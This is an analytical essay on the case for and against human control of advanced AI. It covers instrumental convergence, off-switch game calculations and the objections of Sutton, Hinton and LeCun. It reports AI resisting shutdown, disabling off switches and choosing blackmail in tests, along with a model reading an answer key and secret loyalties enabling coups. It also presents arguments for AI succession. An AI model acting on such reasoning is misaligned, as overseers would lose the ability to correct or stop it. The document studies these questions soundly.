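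The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues reviews evidence and makes no policy recommendations. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and governments and international bodies nominated an advisory panel. The report treats loss of control as a risk that deserves study, but records wide disagreement among experts about how likely it is.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went much further, publishing a statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed "safely and controllably". Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Yao signed. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had not signed when the statement was published, though all three had signed the sentence on extinction two years earlier. It is more likely that they objected to a ban on what their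 companies had set out to build than that they had stopped wanting control.

Many of their employees have backed a less drastic measure. They signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, which asked the American government to help build the means of slowing AI development in case that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

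## The argument for keeping control

Surveys and signed statements record what experts favour but seldom set out why. The usual argument for keeping control has four premises:

1. Developers may build AI systems that can act on a large scale without people.
2. Nobody can yet verify that such a system's goals match what people want.
3. A capable system with the wrong goal has reason to resist correction.
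4. People could not undo some of the resulting harms.

The conclusion is that people should keep the ability to correct and stop these systems. In the third premise, "has reason to" means only that resisting would help the system reach its goal. The system need not feel anything. The argument also relies on an unstated premise, that the benefits of control outweigh its drawbacks, which some critics of keeping control deny.

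### How the argument developed

In *Can digital computers think?*, a 1951 BBC radio talk, Alan Turing said that even if people could keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they should feel greatly humbled as a species. In another text from about the same time, he expected the machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. He may not have meant this as a serious forecast. *Irony with a Point* notes that he had been discussing intellectuals who would be afraid of losing their jobs.

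Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, worried that people would give machines the wrong instructions. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he recalled the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom fetches water as ordered until he nearly drowns. Similarly, a machine that planned a war by badly chosen rules might win on points but sacrifice everything the country cared about, including its survival. Wiener feared that people would often be unable to step in because the machine would finish before they understood what it was doing. In his argument, a machine could cause disaster without resisting anyone if it acted quickly, had the wrong purpose and did something nobody could reverse.

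I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, added the idea that machines would design better machines. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that the resulting "explosion" might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. In a better-known paper from the 1960s, he called the first "ultraintelligent" machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The technology site Gizmodo points out that people who quote this line usually drop the condition. They also tend to leave out the paper's opening sentence, in which Good wrote that human survival depended on building such a machine early.

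The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument most of its present form in a 2012 paper and his book *Superintelligence* (2014). His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so a system would not come to share human values just by becoming more intelligent. He also developed the idea of instrumental convergence, which the third premise depends on.

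In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell argued that engineers should stop building machines with fixed goals. He proposed machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. These machines would start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from human behaviour. Russell considers the off switch the core of the control problem, because people who can switch a machine off may be able to control it in other ways too.

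### Acting at scale with unverified goals

Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, disputes the strongest form of the first premise, that AI systems will improve themselves until they surpass people at everything. Klainerman, a mathematician, accepts that AI systems already improve parts of themselves. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own coding software and tests the changes, and AlphaEvolve has improved algorithms that its developers use to train the language model it runs on. But in each case people supplied the objective. He asks what numerical score a system could have optimised to discover calculus, or to get from Newton's mechanics to general relativity. He compares the problem to creating life in a laboratory, where chemists have made many of the components but cannot get them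 to sustain one another.

This is a serious objection to Good's explosion, and Klainerman is right that those who predict one should explain how it would work. It is less damaging to the first premise, which does not mention new concepts or self-improvement. Klainerman describes OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the flow of fluids, which reportedly took as many as 10,000 AI agents working together. A system that could direct that much work at a company's accounts or a country's power grid could do a lot of damage without inventing new concepts such as calculus. Sienicki and Sienicki argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) that fairly limited systems can be hard to control if people deploy them widely enough or connect them to important decisions.

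The second premise, that nobody can yet verify a system's goals, is easier to defend. Developers can test what a system does, but different goals may lead to the same behaviour. The image classifier that recognised huskies by the absence of snow passed its tests with the wrong rule. Similarly, an AI agent that behaves well in every test might have the goal its developers intended or another goal that leads to the same behaviour in those tests. More testing rules out some of these other goals, but no finite number of tests rules out all of them.

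The right goal for an AI system is also hard to specify. People cannot write down everything they care about, so the system would have to infer much of it from their choices, which give incomplete information. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes a system that learns how much butter somebody likes in her risotto by seeing which of two amounts she prefers. After thirty comparisons it can predict her choices fairly well, but it can learn only the order of her preferences, not their strength. Strength hardly matters for butter, but it would matter for a risky decision, where the system must weigh a small chance of something terrible against a large chance of something good.

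Bostrom's thesis requires only that a system can know what people want without adopting it as a goal. Two reviewers of Russell's book doubted that a really intelligent machine could have a badly wrong goal. Russell had imagined a robot that suffocates humanity to make the oceans less acidic. David Leslie, an ethicist, struggled to see any intelligence in this, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thought general intelligence could not exist without common sense and social judgment. They are probably right that such a machine would understand that people objected, but it might still carry on, as a successful fraudster does even though he understands that his victims would object.

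Sienicki and Sienicki define a capability–control gap as the difference between what AI systems can do at time *t* and people's combined capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt them, written *G*(*t*) = *C*_AI(*t*) − *C*_control(*t*). The gap widens if systems improve faster than people's ability to govern them. They admit that neither quantity has an agreed measure. A widening gap would not prove that control was inadequate, since the safeguards might have started with a large margin, and a constant gap might have been too wide all along.

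### Instrumental convergence

An instrumental goal is one worth pursuing because it helps achieve something else. Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different final goals give rise to some of the same instrumental goals. An AI system with the goal of curing a disease and one with the goal of selling shoes could both benefit from more money and computing power, and neither could pursue its goal after being switched off. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro identified self-preservation as one of these shared instrumental goals in 2008.

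The same reasoning applies to correcting an AI's goal. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to maximise sales, and later realises that it should have said profit. The agent would sell less if it pursued profit, so under its current goal it should avoid the change. Even good reasons for the change would not persuade the agent, because it would judge the change by its effect on sales.

A system has reason to resist being switched off only if it gains more than it loses by resisting. If finishing a task is worth 100 points to a system, and it estimates a 5% chance that somebody will switch it off first, the off switch lowers its expected score by 5 points. It does better by disabling the switch if the drawbacks, including the effort, any penalty its designers have set and the risk that somebody notices, add up to less than 5 points. The third premise therefore applies only to systems that plan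 ahead, take possible intervention into account and can prevent it without losing more than they gain. A chatbot that answers one question and stops does not meet these conditions. An AI agent that can manage a project for months probably comes closer, because it has to anticipate obstacles, which include a person with an off switch.

Sienicki and Sienicki, drawing on the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, also state the claim conditionally. Control over resources or decisions might help a system pursue some other objective, but it does not follow that every capable AI system must seek power or resist intervention. This conditional claim is weaker than some popular versions of the argument, but it is enough to justify precautions if developers cannot tell in advance which of their systems will meet the conditions.

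### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and led AI research at Facebook for years, thinks this line of reasoning projects human nature onto machines. In a 2019 article, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate or to survive. People have these drives because they evolved as a social species whose members competed for status and mates. LeCun often cites orangutans, which are nearly as clever as people but live mostly alone and show little interest in dominating anyone. AI systems did not evolve this way, so he sees no reason for them to want power unless someone builds that desire in.

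The reply is that the third premise doesn't require such a drive. In a public exchange with LeCun on Facebook that year, Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that would disable the person. If pressing the button has no downside for the robot, its best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing it, however small the chance of being switched off. Nobody gave the robot a survival instinct. Survival is useful to it only because it has a goal to achieve.

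LeCun answered that the robot would have no reason to preserve itself once it had delivered the coffee. He added that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, and that a competent designer would include a way to add new safeguards when the machine misbehaved in an unforeseen way. He said people do something similar with laws.

The first point is a good one, because limited tasks are probably safer than open-ended ones, but companies also want AI agents for work that never ends, such as running a supply chain. Adding safeguards later is a way of correcting the system, so LeCun was recommending human control. He differed from Russell over how hard it would be to keep. If Russell is right, a machine with the wrong goal has a reason to interfere with such corrections. Formal work suggests that designing around this is difficult. *The shutdown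 problem* (2024) proves three theorems suggesting that agents that meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to stop people from pressing a shutdown button, or try to get them to press it, even when the agents must give something up to do so.

### The off-switch game

Russell's own remedy was to make the machine uncertain about its goal, so that it would have a reason to keep the off switch working. He and three colleagues tested the idea with a mathematical model in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). The robot in the model aims to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. When considering an action, it can act at once, bypassing the off switch; switch itself off; or defer, which means proposing the action to the person and waiting while she either allows it or switches the robot off.

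Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth +10 to its user with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and shutting down is worth 0. If the robot leaves the off switch to her and she judges correctly, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, which is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. The robot therefore does better by leaving the switch alone.

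Now suppose she errs with probability *p*, whether the action is good or bad. She allows a good action with probability 1 − *p* and a bad one with probability *p*, so deferring is worth 0.6 × (1 − *p*) × 10 − 0.4 × *p* × 10 = 6 − 10*p*. Deferring is better than acting at once only if *p* is below 0.4.

That threshold is also the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts. With equal stakes on both sides, a robot inclined to act should defer only to somebody who errs less often than it would. The more confident the robot is, the more reliable she has to be:

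| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring | Deferring is better while *p* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 − 10*p* | 0.4 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 − 10*p* | 0.1 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10*p* | 0.01 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 − 10*p* | never |

A robot that is certain of its goal, and certain that an action serves that goal, gains nothing by deferring to a human supervisor. It does as well by deferring as by acting only if the supervisor never makes mistakes. This is a problem for controlling systems more capable than people, since they might have good reason to think they make fewer mistakes than their supervisors.

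The result is more encouraging when a mistake could do great harm. Suppose the robot calculates a 99% chance that an action is worth +10 and a 1% chance that it is worth −1,000. Acting at once then has an expected value of −0.1, and deferring is the best option even if the person overseeing it errs almost half the time. So a confident system could still have reason to defer on the decisions that matter most, as long as it accounted for how bad the outcome might be for people.

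Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a more general result. If the person judges correctly, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. For a person who sometimes errs, they assume that the robot's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The advantage of deferring over the best alternative is then

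Δ = *σ*² E[*π*′] − |*μ*| Pr(*C*).

Here *π* is the probability that she allows an action of a given value, and E[*π*′] measures how strongly her decision responds to that value. *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if something random, such as lightning, triggered the switch. The first term is what it gains because she tends to stop bad actions more than good ones. If she stops good and bad actions equally often, the first term is zero and the robot has no reason to wait for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler switch it off.

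### What the model assumes

The largest assumption is that the robot already has the right final goal, to do what is best for the person, and is uncertain only about the details. A robot that was uncertain how many paperclips she wanted, but cared about paperclips for their own sake, would have no such reason to defer. The game therefore depends on developers having already solved a large part of the problem in the second premise. It also assumes that the robot weighs its options by expected value. Neth (2025) points out in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that nothing in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to such a rule.

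The game involves only one decision, and the person is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needed to know and then decide for itself. Over many decisions, a robot would also learn more about the person's preferences, and it would have less reason to defer as it became more certain of them. They also assume that the person makes fewer mistakes as the stakes rise. That seems plausible for booking a holiday, but a person facing an unfamiliar decision about a national power grid may well be less reliable than usual.

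Even if the robot's goal is right, the advantage of deferring can be tiny. In one of Neth's examples, an AI assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for a woman called Alice, and thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking her first is worth 40.5. The advantage would disappear if the assistant misheard her answer a little more than 1% of the time, or if asking took up time worth more than half a point to her.

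Neth also doubts that an AI system would always value learning what people prefer. The mathematics behind the game resembles a 1967 theorem by the same I. J. Good, which shows that a rational agent never expects to do worse by getting free information. The theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected value and is certain to update its beliefs perfectly. But perfect updating can take an impractical amount of computation, so an advanced system might reasonably expect to make mistakes sometimes. Designers might also prefer a system that pays special attention to worst cases, and such systems sometimes do better by their own standards if they avoid information.

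*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a balance designers have to strike in how uncertain they make a system. A robot that is too certain has little reason to let people switch it off, and one that is too uncertain keeps asking and is of little use. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, and extra caution reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. Developers who want a robot to defer more readily than the evidence warrants therefore have to accept a less useful product.

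Later versions of the game change some of its assumptions but reach the same central result. Benavoli and colleagues had the robot learn from the choices of a person with limited judgment, and again found that it would leave its off switch alone only if it was uncertain about what she valued. Uncertainty is therefore necessary, but Neth's examples show that it is not sufficient. The game is best read as a proof that a capable system could have a reason to accept correction, so intelligence and obedience need not conflict. It offers much less assurance that the systems developers build will have such a reason.

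### Irreversible harm and the weight of each premise

Some harm from AI would be permanent. A developer cannot recall a model after strangers have copied it, and nobody can bring back a patient who died because of a bad decision. The fourth premise is usually about larger harms. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three permanent outcomes: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation cannot recover, and a lasting loss of human influence over the future, which might happen even while people remained alive and prosperous. They argue that no disaster, however severe, is by itself evidence of any of these. People live in many places and adapt, so anyone who argues that a disaster would lead to extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and recovery would all fail.

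This makes the fourth premise harder to establish than campaigners often suggest, at least for extinction, but it is easier to establish for loss of control itself. People who keep control can always give it up later, but if they lose the ability to correct AI systems, they also lose the means of reversing that loss. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when a development such as damming a valley is irreversible and people expect to learn more about its effects, keeping the choice open has a value of its own. The same reasoning favours keeping control while so much about AI is unknown. It does not justify keeping control whatever the consequences, because delay can also do permanent harm, for instance if people die of diseases that AI might have helped to cure.

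The third premise and the strongest version of the first are the most disputed, but the conclusion depends less on the third than the amount of argument about it suggests. Wiener argued for keeping control without relying on it. If a powerful system may have the wrong goal, and some of its mistakes would be permanent, people need to be able to correct the system even if it would never resist them. The conclusion therefore depends mainly on the second and fourth premises. LeCun accepts something close to the second, since he expects designers to need ways of fixing behaviour they did not foresee.

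The third premise matters most for how early people have to act. Developers can wait for a problem to appear and then correct it only if AI systems will not resist. Otherwise, they have to secure control before they need it, and a rival who skips that work gets ahead. Surveys of AI researchers cannot settle whether the danger is 1% or 20%. The answer affects how much delay is worth accepting more than it affects whether the ability to stop is worth having at all.

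### Reasons that need no catastrophe

Accountability is one reason to keep control even of AI systems that work well. Someone refused bail can normally ask who made the decision and why, and can appeal to somebody with the power to change it. If nobody understood the decision or could have altered it, nobody can properly answer for it. For this reason, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require that responsibility trace back to a person.

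Putting a person in charge does not guarantee that the person controls the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, who gave people the files of defendants awaiting trial, with or without a risk score from an algorithm. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and under some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them, because people anchored on the score. A judge who did the same would be formally responsible for a decision that mostly followed the algorithm. Approving each decision is the strongest form of control, but a person with too many cases tends to approve them without reading them. A person can instead supervise the system and step in when something looks wrong, or set its objectives and review its overall results, but both alternatives leave individual decisions to the machine.

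Another reason is legitimacy, the right to rule as opposed to the power to do so. In a 2016 article, the philosopher John Danaher argued that reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of public decisions even if it improves them, because people can no longer understand or take part in the process that governs them. This objection applies even to an accurate tax assessment if no citizen, official or court can follow it, but it applies less, if at all, to a private company's film recommendations, since nobody has to obey them.

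The case for self-government long predates AI. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill rejected the common view that a perfectly good despot would be the best form of government. He argued that such a ruler would have to manage everything for people, who would lose the habit of thinking and acting for themselves. More recently, the philosopher Philip Pettit has defined freedom as not being subject to anybody's arbitrary power. On this view, a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could stop being kind at any time and the slave could do nothing about it. People under a benevolent AI system that they could not stop would be in a similar position.

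None of this rules out delegation. A parliament that lets an independent central bank set interest rates is still self-governing, because it can change the law and take the power back. It could delegate decisions to an AI system on the same terms, if it really could take them back. But these reasons do not support control by a single company or ruler with perfectly obedient AI, since everyone else would be under a power they could not check. People who care only about how well everyone lives, and not about who decides, may find these reasons unpersuasive. For them, the argument for control depends on the risks.

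## Objections to keeping humans in control

Several prominent critics expect AI to become very capable but dispute that the benefits of human control outweigh its drawbacks. Some think AI should eventually replace people, or that people could not stay in charge of it. Others worry that if control succeeded, a few people might use obedient AI to dominate everyone else, or that AI systems might have interests of their own that control would violate.

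### Letting AI succeed humanity

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. He is probably the best-known defender of succession, the view that people should let AI take over from them as the leading form of intelligence. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four steps towards the conclusion that succession is inevitable:

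1. No government or organisation can impose a single view of how the world should run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power.

The successors might be AI systems or people who had augmented themselves with AI. Sutton did not say when they would take over. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports that he had previously put the chance of something like AGI at one in four by 2030 and one in two by 2040. However, an AI system could match people long before it had power over them.

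Patel accepted all four steps, but the first and last are open to doubt. Countries without a common government have still agreed to restrict some technologies, such as the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. And the most intelligent people seldom run countries. Sutton could reply that people differ little in intelligence, and that chimpanzees, which are much less intelligent than people, now depend on human decisions for their survival. That is a reasonable answer, but it shows only that a large gap in intelligence can lead to a loss of power, not that it must do so when the less intelligent side builds the other and chooses what to train it for.

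Even if succession were inevitable, it would not follow that people should welcome or hasten it. Death is inevitable, but people still go to the doctor to delay it. Sutton himself says succession could turn out well or badly, so he needs reasons other than inevitability for thinking it would be good.

Sutton bases his main argument on the history of the universe. In his account, dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and living things are now giving rise to designed entities. People, animals and plants are replicators, which copy themselves without understanding how they work. Designers would understand the minds they made, so they could change them faster and in more ways. Sutton thinks people should be proud of starting this transition and can choose to regard AI systems as their offspring. He also thinks no species is entitled to control the long-term future.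 He considers the present world "pretty bad", which makes him more open to change.

Sutton also compares AI to offspring when discussing the off switch. A *Wall Street Journal* essay, excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, reports Sutton asking whether a parent would want a button for turning off a child who did the wrong thing. Asked whether he would be at peace with AI wiping out humanity, he answered that there was nothing "sacred about human DNA", and that humanity's end would be OK if people really were "holding the universe back".

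Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly holds a similar view. According to the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, which the same essay recounts, Page called digital life the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution and wanted to let the best minds win. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) quotes a report that Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" at Musk's 2015 birthday party for preferring humans to future digital life forms, and that Musk replied that he was pro-human. These are second-hand accounts of private conversations, so they are a poor guide to exactly what Page believes. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, told the essay's author that few people think AI should replace humanity, but that those who do are very influential.

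One can reject succession without favouring humans over machines. Suppose conscious experience is what matters, whether it occurs in a brain or a computer. Replacing people with AI would then be a catastrophe if the AI systems were not conscious, and nobody has a reliable way to find out whether they would be. A mind that wins a competition for resources is also not necessarily better in any other way. The essay makes a similar point, calling this part of the case for succession a version of "might makes right".

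Patel objected that kinship is no reason to hand over power. He pointed out that Nazis were human too, and that people would worry if they knew the next generation would be Nazis. He also said that someone unhappy with the tsar in the 1900s should still have asked what kind of change a revolution would bring before supporting it. He suggested that people treat AI as good parents treat their children, giving it values such as honesty without planning its whole life. Sutton asked whether there were any values everyone could agree on. Patel didn't think so, but said this does not stop parents from giving their children a good education.

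The comparison with children supports more control than Sutton suggests. Parents cannot switch their children off, but they restrain them for years while they are small, and the police can restrain an adult who turns out to be dangerous. Nobody could restrain an AI system that had become more powerful than everyone else.

Sutton also told Patel that change should be voluntary rather than imposed on people, which may be the best argument against succession any time soon. Most American adults in the Associated Press poll thought it important to keep AI under human control, so succession now would go against their wishes. They might change their minds later, but their agreement would mean little unless they could still refuse. Today's AI also fits Sutton's description of replicators better than his picture of designed minds, because developers train frontier models without understanding much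 about how they work.

### Hinton's proposal

Geoffrey Hinton agrees that capable AI systems will tend to resist people. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that smart AI systems would quickly develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control (Fortune, 2025). But he thinks trying to keep such machines permanently subservient won't work, as The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports. He instead wants developers to give AI systems something like a maternal instinct, so that they will still care about people once they are more intelligent than people. The only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother.

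Hinton still uses the word "control", but a baby has only limited control over its mother. Its crying can get her to feed it or pick it up, but she decides what the crying means, and the baby can't correct her judgment or stop her from doing something. Hinton seems to accept this. TechCentral.ie quotes him as wanting "AI mothers rather than AI assistants", because you can fire an assistant but not your mother. He would therefore give up the ability to correct and stop a superintelligent system, and rely on alignment alone.

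That alignment would have to last. Futurism's *Mommy Issues* quotes Hinton as saying that most of these AI mothers would not want to lose their maternal instinct "because they don't want us to die". A system that cared about people would have reason to keep caring, since it would expect them to be worse off if it stopped. The same reasoning leads the sales agent to avoid having its goal changed, but here it works in people's favour.

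The same reasoning applies if developers get the instinct slightly wrong. A system that valued people's safety above everything else might forbid them to climb mountains or have children, and would resist any attempt to make it less protective. If people kept control, they could notice the mistake and fix it, but under Hinton's proposal developers would have to get the instinct right before the system became too powerful to correct. Hinton also said only that "most" AI mothers would keep the instinct, so people would need protection from the rest.

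Nobody knows how to give AI such a maternal instinct. Entrepreneur reports that Hinton didn't know either, but thought it vital for researchers to work on it. He sees no good alternative: "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me." TechCentral.ie calls the metaphor sexist, partly because it assumes that care is feminine. That complaint about the wording is fair, but the proposal would be much the same if Hinton had talked about parents instead of mothers.

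Even an AI system that cared about people might be unable to find out what they wanted. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) considers AI that has improved itself until people can no longer follow its thinking. Asking people about its decisions might be like asking a dog that has never been abroad whether to move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can choose between dinner and the park, but that doesn't help much in deciding where to move. The example suggests a limit to Hinton's proposal, which Conitzer does not discuss. A mother can usually work out what a baby needs, partly because the needs are simple. What people want from their government or their work is much more complicated, and they often disagree about it.

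Hinton's proposal makes more sense as a plan for what to do if people can no longer stop AI than as a reason to give up that ability early. Developers would need control while trying to create the instinct, because they would have to test whether they had succeeded and retrain the system if they had not. Hinton signed the October 2025 statement, which made controllability a condition for developing superintelligence.

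### Control by a few people

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, doubts that developers will manage to control superintelligence, but he thinks success would be dangerous too. In a post of 8 September 2026, quoted in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, he wrote that success would create "the most intense concentration of power in human history", with the superintelligences obeying the commands and values of "a tiny handful of people".

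*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a small group might use AI systems to seize power. People who seize power have always needed soldiers to obey orders and officials to carry out policies, and any of them might refuse or reveal the plan. AI systems that could do this work would remove that check.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three main risk factors for AI-enabled coups. A head of state or a company's chief executive could replace staff with AI systems that were loyal to them personally. Somebody could build secret loyalties into AI systems that an army or government later adopted. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI that was much better than anyone else's at tasks such as hacking, persuasion and military planning.

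A coup of this kind would work better with corrigible AI than with AI that resists its users, so research that makes AI more obedient could help the plotters unless something limits whom the AI obeys. To keep the plan secret, the plotters would have to trust their AI systems without letting many people check them, and a misaligned system might use the coup to take power for itself.

A similar concern arises between countries. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", the belief that the first country or company to build superintelligence would gain overwhelming power over all others. People who believe this expect AI systems to take over most AI research, so that even a small lead keeps growing. They think the leader could then develop weapons and defences that left its rivals helpless, and use force or threats to stop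 their AI programmes.

Amadori and colleagues point out that the dominance doctrine assumes whoever builds a superintelligence can control it. People who expect superintelligence to cause human extinction largely agree with the doctrine about the speed of AI progress but reject this assumption. If both groups are right about the speed, a technical solution to the control problem would save humanity from the AI but could leave most people at the mercy of whoever built it first. Others expect AI to replace much human work without making any country unbeatable. The danger would then be smaller, but a government could still use obedient AI against its own citizens.

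LeCun, who doubts that AI will have any drive to dominate, worries about the people who own it. TVW, a broadcaster in Washington State, quotes him as saying that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger" because AI will mediate people's whole "information diet". A company that supplied most people's AI assistants could influence what those people believed about an election without staging a coup or building a superintelligence. Sutton also opposes centralisation, and in the abstract of his talk *The future of AI* he calls for "decentralized cooperation" in place of centralised control based on fear.

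Giving many people their own copies of an AI model would make it harder for one company to dominate, but would also make the AI harder to stop. However, people can share control of an AI system without each having a copy. Most democracies, for example, have one army but divide the power to command, fund and investigate it among different institutions.

How people share control matters as much as how many share it. Suppose three people must all approve any change to an AI system's goals, and each has a 10% chance of being willing to abuse that power. If those chances are independent, the chance that all three are willing is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, compared with 10% if one person decides alone.

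The same rule would be dangerous for shutting the system down, because one corrupt or absent person could prevent it. Letting any one of the three stop the system would be safer, although it would lead to more needless shutdowns. If each had a 10% chance of stopping it for no good reason, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. These figures are invented. The benefit would be smaller if the three people worked for the same company or relied on the same AI system for advice.

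Three people who share control could also abuse it together, so control has to be accountable as well as shared. Outsiders must be able to find out what the people in charge have told the AI to do, and to replace those people. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules against AI helping with coups, audits for secret loyalties, and giving more than one group access to the most capable systems.

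An AI system that followed such rules would sometimes refuse orders, but it could still be under human control. It could refuse to help with a coup and still allow people to correct it or shut it down, just as a soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd without resisting arrest. The refusal would achieve little, though, if the person who gave the order could retrain the system to obey, so no one person should be able to change the system's goals.

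### AI systems with interests of their own

One objection to human control is that AI systems might have moral status, meaning that their interests matter for their own sake. Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports Sutton's argument that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical. The philosophers Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims examine this concern more carefully in *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?* (2025). Developers confine AI systems, monitor them, deceive them during tests, change their goals and shut them down. Doing these things to a person without consent would usually be wrong. Long, Sebo and Sims conclude that if AI systems have interests, keeping people safe from AI is in moderately strong tension with treating AI well. They want researchers to look for measures that do both.

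Schwitzgebel (2025) makes a stronger objection in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*. He uses "person" for an AI system with moral standing similar to a human's, for example because it is rational and has a rich capacity for joy and suffering. People with self-respect sometimes put their own interests first, so nobody can be sure they will never act against the interests of others. Schwitzgebel thinks developers would be creating slaves if they made AI persons who always deferred to humans, even if the AI persons enjoyed deferring.

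A common reply is that safety and AI welfare usually go together. *Understand, align, cooperate* accepts that they sometimes conflict but calls the choice between them a false one, because many of the best ways to protect AI systems would also protect people. For example, developers have less reason to confine an AI system that has the goals they intended. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a collection of expert forecasts, some respondents expected the two aims to conflict. Others wanted to pursue welfare through safety, since people have often treated other beings badly and are unlikely to make sacrifices for AI systems' rights unless people benefit too. One suggestion was to let AI systems own property and make contracts. This might give them a reason to cooperate, but it would also give them resources that could make them harder to control.

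Some experimental evidence suggests that treating AI systems better could make them safer. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) define functional welfare as behaviour that resembles that of a being doing well or badly, and that varies with how well the AI model represents itself as meeting its goals. A model could have functional welfare without feeling anything. When the researchers repeatedly rejected answers from Google's Gemma 3 27B, the model showed more signs of frustration and became more likely to break rules. For example, the rate at which it read an answer key rose by 38 percentage points. Training the model on its own narrated solutions reduced both the signs of frustration and the rule-breaking.

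Jhaveri and colleagues tested only one model and call their results preliminary. They also discuss a more dramatic experiment, in which Sofroniew and colleagues strengthened a pattern in a model's internal activity associated with desperation. The model's rate of choosing blackmail in a test rose from 22% to 72%. However, ordinary conversation generally affects a model less than directly altering its internal activity does.

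If these results hold up, developers have a practical reason to avoid putting models in such states, whether or not models can suffer. But Schwitzgebel's objection would still apply. Training a model to be less frustrated might relieve its distress, if it has any, or might only teach it to hide the distress. Either way, developers would be making the model more content to do what they want, which is the kind of design he objects to.

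A better answer is that control can be justified even over beings with moral status. A government may quarantine somebody who has done nothing wrong if the danger is serious and the restrictions are no stricter or longer than necessary. Similarly, people could be justified in restricting an AI system while they could not verify its goals. They would have to avoid needless deception and cruelty, and relax the restrictions as they got better at checking what the system would do. Shutting down an AI system may also be less serious than killing a person, because a developer who keeps a copy can start it again.

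Quarantine is an imperfect comparison, because developers choose to create an AI system and shape its goals, whereas a government does not create the people it quarantines. Developers could avoid the problem by not building AI systems that might be persons, but nobody has a reliable way to identify them. Giving up control would not necessarily protect AI systems, because one that took power might treat the others worse than people had.

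### Whether to have control and who should have it

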